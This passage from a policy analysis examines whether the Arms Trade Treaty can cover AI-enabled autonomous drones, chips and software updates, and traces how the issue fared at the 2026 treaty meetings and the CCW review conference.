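The ATT itself probably did not require Canada to control the cameras. According to Holtom, negotiators generally saw Article 4, on parts and components, as a way to stop sellers from evading the treaty by shipping weapons as kits. A camera on its own is not a kit for a drone. Some also read the article as covering parts specially designed for military use, as many national control lists do. That reading would probably cover the MX-15D, since Canada licensed WESCAM's cameras as military equipment.

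Gallagher also argued that Article 11 obliged Canada to investigate the diversion of the cameras and to refuse further exports if the allegations proved credible. But Article 11 covers only complete weapons in the eight categories. It would apply to Turkish drones if a state party sold them, but Turkey is not a state party. Canada's own law is broader and was the stronger basis for stopping the camera exports.

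### The Nvidia computer in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *The New York Times* reported on 24 August that a fully autonomous drone had killed them. According to Meduza's summary of the article, *NYT* (2026), the newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this and other Molniya drones.

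The investigators found cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six drones had sent no radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. One minicomputer was not encrypted, so they could see stored pictures of the terrain and code that, they said, showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to attack. They believe that a person programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that the software chose the final target there, perhaps a propane tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

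This is strong evidence of autonomous flight. The claim about target selection depends more on the Ukrainian experts' reading of the code. They showed reporters two other drones with Nvidia modules, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

The minicomputer is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Nvidia did not design it for military use (Help Net Security, *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, 2026), so even the broader reading of Article 4, which would include the WESCAM camera, does not cover it. If a supplier shipped the computer with the airframe, warhead and motor of a listed weapon, Article 4 could cover the whole kit. A reseller who ships the computer by itself does not need an ATT assessment, and the treaty's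 rules on brokers apply only to complete weapons.

The treaty also did not apply to the finished drone in this case. Russia is not a party, and it used the weapon itself, so there was no sale to another country to assess. Controls on dual-use electronics, which governments operate separately from the ATT, are better suited to the chip, though its availability through resale shows how easily buyers can get round them.

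### A targeting model sent as an update

Suppose a state party exports a drone that needs a person to approve every attack. Two years later, the manufacturer sends the buyer a file with a new targeting model that lets the drone attack without approval. The buyer has acquired an autonomous weapon, although no new hardware has crossed a border.

If the model had been on the drone when it was sold, officials could have considered it as part of the weapon. A model sent separately is not a combat aircraft, and it is hard to call it a part that provides the capability to assemble one. Bolton and Zwijnenburg wrote that the treaty contains "no provisions for regulating transfers of technologies". In March 2013, Peru presented a statement signed by 11 states that called for adding "technologies" to Article 4, but the final text does not include the word. That omission makes it hard to argue that the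 treaty covers software by implication.

Bolton and Zwijnenburg thought the treaty would cover someone who downloaded the plans for a gun and printed it. That is hard to reconcile with their point about technology, because the plans are not a gun. The American government acted against servers that hosted such plans, but over possible breaches of its own export rules.

National law can cover software more easily than the treaty can. Global Affairs Canada reported that some permits still valid for Turkey during its review covered flight-simulator software and technical data. Canada's export law refers to "goods and technology", so a targeting model could need a permit if it matched an item on the control list.

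The original export assessment offers a partial solution. Article 7(2) requires governments to consider measures that would reduce the risk, and an exporting government could make the sale conditional on its approval of later changes to the targeting software. Without that condition, Article 7(7) would only encourage the government to reassess its authorisation when it learned of an update.

### Four ways to widen the treaty's coverage

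Governments have several options, which differ in how many countries must agree and in whether they could cover the chip and the software update.

| Route | Who must agree | Whom it binds | Chip and software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader national control lists | One government | Exporters under that country's law | Covered if the country lists them |
| Shared interpretation | States parties at their conference | A recommendation would bind nobody by itself | Difficult to fit into the existing text |
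| Guidance on export assessments | States parties | Voluntary | Covered only as part of a listed weapon |
| Amendment | At least three-quarters of those voting | Parties that accept it | Depends on the new wording |

Broader national lists are the quickest route. Holtom estimated in 2021 that at least 38 parties based their lists on the European Union's military list or the Wassenaar Arrangement's. Wassenaar's experts update their list more often than the Register's experts update theirs, so parties that follow Wassenaar can add new technology without reopening the ATT. But coverage is uneven. Of the 63 parties with public initial reports, only 53 said they had a control list.

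A shared interpretation would be most useful for drones. Stohl and Dick wanted the parties to state openly that the Register's 2016 definitions apply to the ATT. The Conference of States Parties could recommend this, since Article 17(4) lets it consider questions of interpretation and developments in conventional arms. It could not plausibly interpret the treaty's list of weapons, which includes tanks, warships and rifles, to cover general-purpose computers.

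Guidance on export assessments would not change which items the treaty covers. It could list questions for officials to ask about a covered weapon that uses AI, such as how the manufacturer tested it, where it is safe to use, and who can change its software. Governments could start using such guidance without settling every dispute about definitions, but it would not apply to items they do not assess.

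SIPRI's proposals combine interpretation and amendment. Holtom suggested three ways to keep the ATT in line with the Register. The conference could recommend each new set of definitions, the parties could amend Article 2(1) to match, or they could delete the words in Article 5(3) that tie the minimum to the treaty's entry into force. With the last option, they would not have to act again whenever the Register changed. But the Register does not cover parts and components, so none of the three would help with the WESCAM camera, the chip or the update. Holtom alternatively suggested a working group of the parties to compare national lists, look for gaps and eventually perhaps recommend amendments or additional protocols. He cautioned that any review should also consider the extra work of reporting and enforcement.

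Article 20 makes amending the treaty slow. Parties could first propose amendments in December 2020, six years after the treaty took effect, and the conference may now consider proposals only every three years. If the count starts with the 2021 conference, the next opportunity is in 2027. The Secretariat must circulate a proposal at least 180 days before the meeting, and within 120 days of circulation a majority of parties, currently 60 of 118, must say they support considering it.

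The conference must then try to reach consensus. If it fails, three-quarters of the parties voting yes or no can adopt the amendment as a last resort. The amendment takes effect 90 days after a majority of parties have formally accepted it, and only for those that have. The others remain bound by the old text, so exporters could work under two versions of the treaty for years.

An amendment would also be difficult to word. Bolton and Zwijnenburg listed possible changes, including putting "all conventional weapons" in Article 2 and "technologies" in Article 4. The first would cover armed ground robots and small armed boats. The second might not cover the targeting model unless the parties also changed the phrase about the capability to assemble a weapon. An amendment broad enough to include the Nvidia computer would affect a great many civilian buyers, and under the treaty's preamble, arms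 controls should not hamper legitimate trade in technology "for peaceful purposes".

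## How has the idea fared at treaty meetings?

Governments began a structured discussion of the ATT's scope (the weapons and items it covers) in 2025. AI has come up in those talks, but the states parties have not agreed to extend the treaty to AI or to clarify how the existing text applies to it. The papers for CSP12, the annual conference in August 2026, included no amendment. Control Arms has applied most of the pressure for a wider scope, and there is little sign that Project Ploughshares has pursued Marijan's 2020 suggestion at the meetings.

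### Project Ploughshares at the conferences

The institute attends treaty meetings as part of the Control Arms coalition. Project Ploughshares' *11th Conference of States Parties to the ATT* (2025), a short notice on its website, announced that Gallagher would join the coalition at the conference in Geneva from 25 to 29 August 2025. The notice does not mention AI. On 26 August Gallagher spoke at a side event about Yemen. The institute has long opposed Canadian arms sales to countries involved in the war there.

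A year later, Project Ploughshares was one of more than 30 groups in the Control Arms delegation to CSP12, according to the conference's final report. The report's list of documents includes papers from several other organisations but none from the institute. The ATT Secretariat's programme shows no event with AI or autonomous weapons in its title, and no side event that Project Ploughshares organised. The side events covered subjects such as gender-based violence, ammunition and illegal shipments by sea. These records would not show whether someone from the institute raised AI in conversation or from the audience.

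Gallagher's own request for more discussion of Articles 6 and 7 has fared better. CSP12 encouraged states to keep examining how they apply the two articles, and Control Arms helped run a side event on how much discretion the articles leave to governments. Many others also wanted this discussion, and the final report does not credit Gallagher or the institute.

### Control Arms asks for a discussion of scope

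Between conferences, states discuss how to carry out the treaty in the Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation (WGETI). The April draft of the group's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) explains how scope came onto its agenda. In 2025 the group found that many parties still had no comprehensive national control list, and it considered this the most pressing problem. It also identified difficulties with parts and components, with recognising controlled items at the border, and with new technologies. CSP11 asked for a more detailed discussion, which began in March 2026.

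Charlie Linney delivered the coalition's statement at that meeting. Its text, Control Arms' *ATT Scope* (2026), traces most of the treaty's categories to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which dates from 1991. Linney said that some people had thought the list too narrow and out of date even when states adopted the treaty. Linney added that the list left out some explosive weapons, such as grenades and military explosives, and had not kept up with new technology. Autonomous weapons, some uncrewed systems and directed-energy weapons (such as lasers) might fall outside the treaty, "depending on individual states' interpretations". Control Arms asked the working group for a substantive discussion of how to close these gaps.

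The qualification about interpretations matters because, on a reasonable reading, the treaty already covers large armed drones that choose their own targets. Control Arms had a stronger point about small or unusual machines that fit no category well. Its statement did not propose an amendment or new definitions, or mention Project Ploughshares. Although the institute works with Control Arms, the statement is not evidence of what the institute itself wanted from the meeting.

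### How the working group responded

The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation (2026) published its final report in July. The report summarises the debate without naming most speakers and does not mention Linney's statement. Some delegations spoke about dual-use technology, the blurred line between civilian and military applications, and the challenges of AI. Others warned against focusing too much on new technology, because small arms and components were still the priority for many states.

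The United Kingdom also briefed the group on the latest review of the UN Register. The Register's experts had reaffirmed that countries should report uncrewed weapons that meet the existing definitions. They regarded warships as a priority because the Register does not capture smaller uncrewed vessels with advanced capabilities. Their review produced no concrete outcome. The Small Arms Survey, a research organisation, worked with Panama and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) to raise the same gap in the ATT. The discussion that followed was mainly about smuggling and diversion by sea.

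The chair, Colonel Philippe Lejeune of France, acknowledged the comments on dual-use technology but recalled that "the ATT applies to conventional arms". That is a good reason not to expect the treaty to control a general-purpose computer like the one Ukrainian investigators found in Russian drones. But an armed drone that selects its own targets is a conventional weapon by any ordinary definition, so his remark does not settle how the treaty applies to it. The working group's report does not distinguish between the two cases, so it is unclear whether the delegations that warned against new technology also objected to discussing autonomous weapons.

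The most contested proposal was for an informal group on scope and national control lists, which a speaker suggested in 2025. Its supporters wanted technical experts to compare countries' published lists and draft general recommendations. Holtom had made a similar suggestion in 2021. When delegations discussed the idea again in May 2026, some worried that the informal group would duplicate existing work and that another set of meetings would reduce participation. Lejeune said the working group's agenda already had nearly as much as one session could cover, and recommended postponing the decision until the next meeting.

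In a commentary for delegates before CSP12, Control Arms (2026) supported further talks but warned that the agenda would keep growing without direction if each recommendation called only for "continued dialogue". It wanted concrete mechanisms to address gaps in Article 2(1)'s list of weapons, and suggested an informal discussion to find out where progress was possible.

### What CSP12 decided

The conference, held in Geneva from 24 to 28 August 2026, adopted the working group's recommendation on scope unchanged. States will continue to discuss scope and national control lists, consider whether an informal group would be useful, and take account of the lists that other export-control arrangements maintain. The final report contains no deadline for this work and no request for a final document. None of its decisions mentions drones, autonomous weapons or AI. Control Arms therefore got the further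 discussion it had asked for in March, but not the mechanisms it wanted by August.

The Philippines put autonomous weapons before the conference in *Proposed Language on Drones, Autonomous Drones, and Emerging Technologies* (2026), which offered six paragraphs for the outcome document. States would have recognised that armed drones, loitering munitions and "autonomous or increasingly autonomous systems" could make it harder to control transfers responsibly. They would also have exchanged national practices on applying the treaty to such systems, including their components and "enabling software". Other paragraphs covered the risk of attacks on civilians, checks on buyers and the tracing of components.

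The Philippines took care not to reopen the treaty, stating in one paragraph that considering new technologies should not, by itself, expand the categories of weapons or other items that the ATT covers. A targeting model sent separately as an update would therefore have remained outside the treaty unless the existing text already covered it. But governments could have compared how their own laws deal with such an update, which would have been useful to a country that had never considered the question.

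The final report lists the paper but, without explanation, uses none of its language on drones and autonomy. The report's decisions on carrying out the treaty repeat recommendations that the working group had already prepared, so the omission does not prove that governments rejected the Philippine text. Still, a modest proposal with an explicit assurance about scope was not enough to get autonomous weapons into the outcome.

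Attendance also limited what the conference could achieve. Ninety-one parties attended, including China. Turkey, which exports armed drones, attended as a signatory. The final report does not list the United States, Russia or Israel among the participants.

### A strategy that will not change the treaty

CSP11 had also accepted a British proposal to prepare a five-year strategy for the treaty, which could have given scope a more prominent place. The ATT Secretariat's *Development of Elements of a Draft Five-Year Strategy* summarises 37 written submissions, 19 of them from states parties and 14 from civil society organisations. Thirty addressed implementation and 25 addressed Articles 6 and 7. The summary lists new technologies among several emerging risks, together with corruption, organised crime and gender-based violence.

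The Extended ATT Bureau's *Proposed Draft Elements for a Five-Year Strategy for the ATT* (2026) goes further in ruling out changes to the treaty's text. It states that the strategy will not create legal obligations "nor seek to amend the Treaty". Its examples of possible priorities include national control lists, risk-assessment methods and checks after delivery, but not AI or a wider scope. The examples are not binding, so the parties could still add a priority on uncrewed or autonomous weapons.

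CSP12 took note of these elements and asked the next president, the British ambassador David Riley, to develop them into a strategy that CSP13 could adopt when it meets from 23 to 27 August 2027. The working groups are due to discuss scope again in March. One reading of Article 20 suggests that CSP13 is the next conference that may consider amendments. If so, the Secretariat would have to circulate any proposed amendment by about 24 February, before the working groups meet.

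### Should better compliance come first?

Reluctance to reopen the treaty's text extends beyond the strategy. Reports from meetings at Wilton Park, a British centre for policy conferences, found little interest in revising it. The Stimson Center advised states to develop how they apply and interpret the treaty instead. This would help more with large armed drones than with chips and software.

A second objection is that many parties have not yet fully implemented the treaty. Control Arms counts only 53 that regulate parts and components, most of them members of the European Union or the Wassenaar Arrangement. El Salvador, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo told the working group in March that they were still drawing up consolidated control lists. Existing laws on firearms and explosives may fill some of the gaps, but a customs service that is still working out how to classify the weapons already covered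 would have little immediate use for a new category.

Money is also short, and CSP12 warned that unpaid contributions put future meetings at risk. A new group on scope, with its own experts and documents, would compete for the funds and staff needed to help states with basic legislation.

Low reporting rates are a weaker argument for delay than they first appear. Control Arms found that the share of parties submitting annual reports rose from 63 per cent for 2022 to 68 per cent for 2024. In August 2026, Nijs gave a figure of 61 per cent for the latest reports, which were then less than three months overdue. The two figures are not comparable, because the one for 2024 dates from ten months after the deadline. Secrecy is a more serious problem. Governments withheld 31 per cent of reports from the public, and most of the public initial reports are more than nine years old, so outsiders often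 cannot tell from them whether a country's control list now covers armed drones, let alone autonomous ones.

The treaty's safeguards after a sale also receive little attention. In March, Control Arms asked the working group to discuss Article 7(7), on reassessing export licences. Citing Sudan as an example, it argued that open-ended licences were inconsistent with the provision. No other delegation spoke. Such a discussion could also have covered software updates that let a drone attack without approval, with no change to the treaty's scope.

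The main argument for acting on scope without waiting is that the weapons are spreading quickly. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2026) told CSP12 that drones were multiplying among criminal groups and other non-state actors. In Brazil, the criminal organisation Comando Vermelho has used them to drop explosives on police. This is stronger evidence for controls on diversion and commercial drones than for a rule about autonomy. But if a state waits until every party has a complete control list, the machines it wanted to control may already be widely available.

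Waiting for the UN Register is not a reliable alternative either, because its latest review did not close the gap for small uncrewed vessels. The ATT also has no regular occasion to check whether its list is out of date. UNIDIR's *Reviewing the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026) notes that most comparable agreements, including the landmine and cluster munition conventions, require a review conference every five years.

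The objection about compliance is most persuasive for countries with few officials and no arms industry, and much less so for France, Germany and Italy, which are major exporters and already use the EU's detailed military list. These three could agree on how to assess sales of autonomous weapons while other parties worked on basic controls. The parties would then have to accept that some of them would move faster than others in developing the treaty, as they already do on parts and components.

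These are all responses to the general idea of widening or updating the ATT. None answers Marijan's article or refers to a Project Ploughshares proposal.

### The failure to agree on negotiations in Geneva

The institute's preferred solution, a new treaty on autonomous weapons, suffered a setback in November 2026, when the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

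Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on the Monday. The conference ended on Saturday 21 November after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. A later meeting could still adopt it as a binding protocol, but any single country could block that. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result an "empty agreement" that would prolong the discussions for years.

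Without a new treaty, exporters have no agreed list of prohibited autonomous weapons and no common standard of human control. Officials assessing these exports under the ATT must rely on existing humanitarian and human rights law, and they may disagree about how much human control is enough.

The ATT has one advantage over the CCW. Russia and the United States are not parties, so they cannot block its decisions, and an amendment does not need consensus. But a new rule would bind neither country, and it would not affect weapons that a state builds and uses itself, such as the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia.
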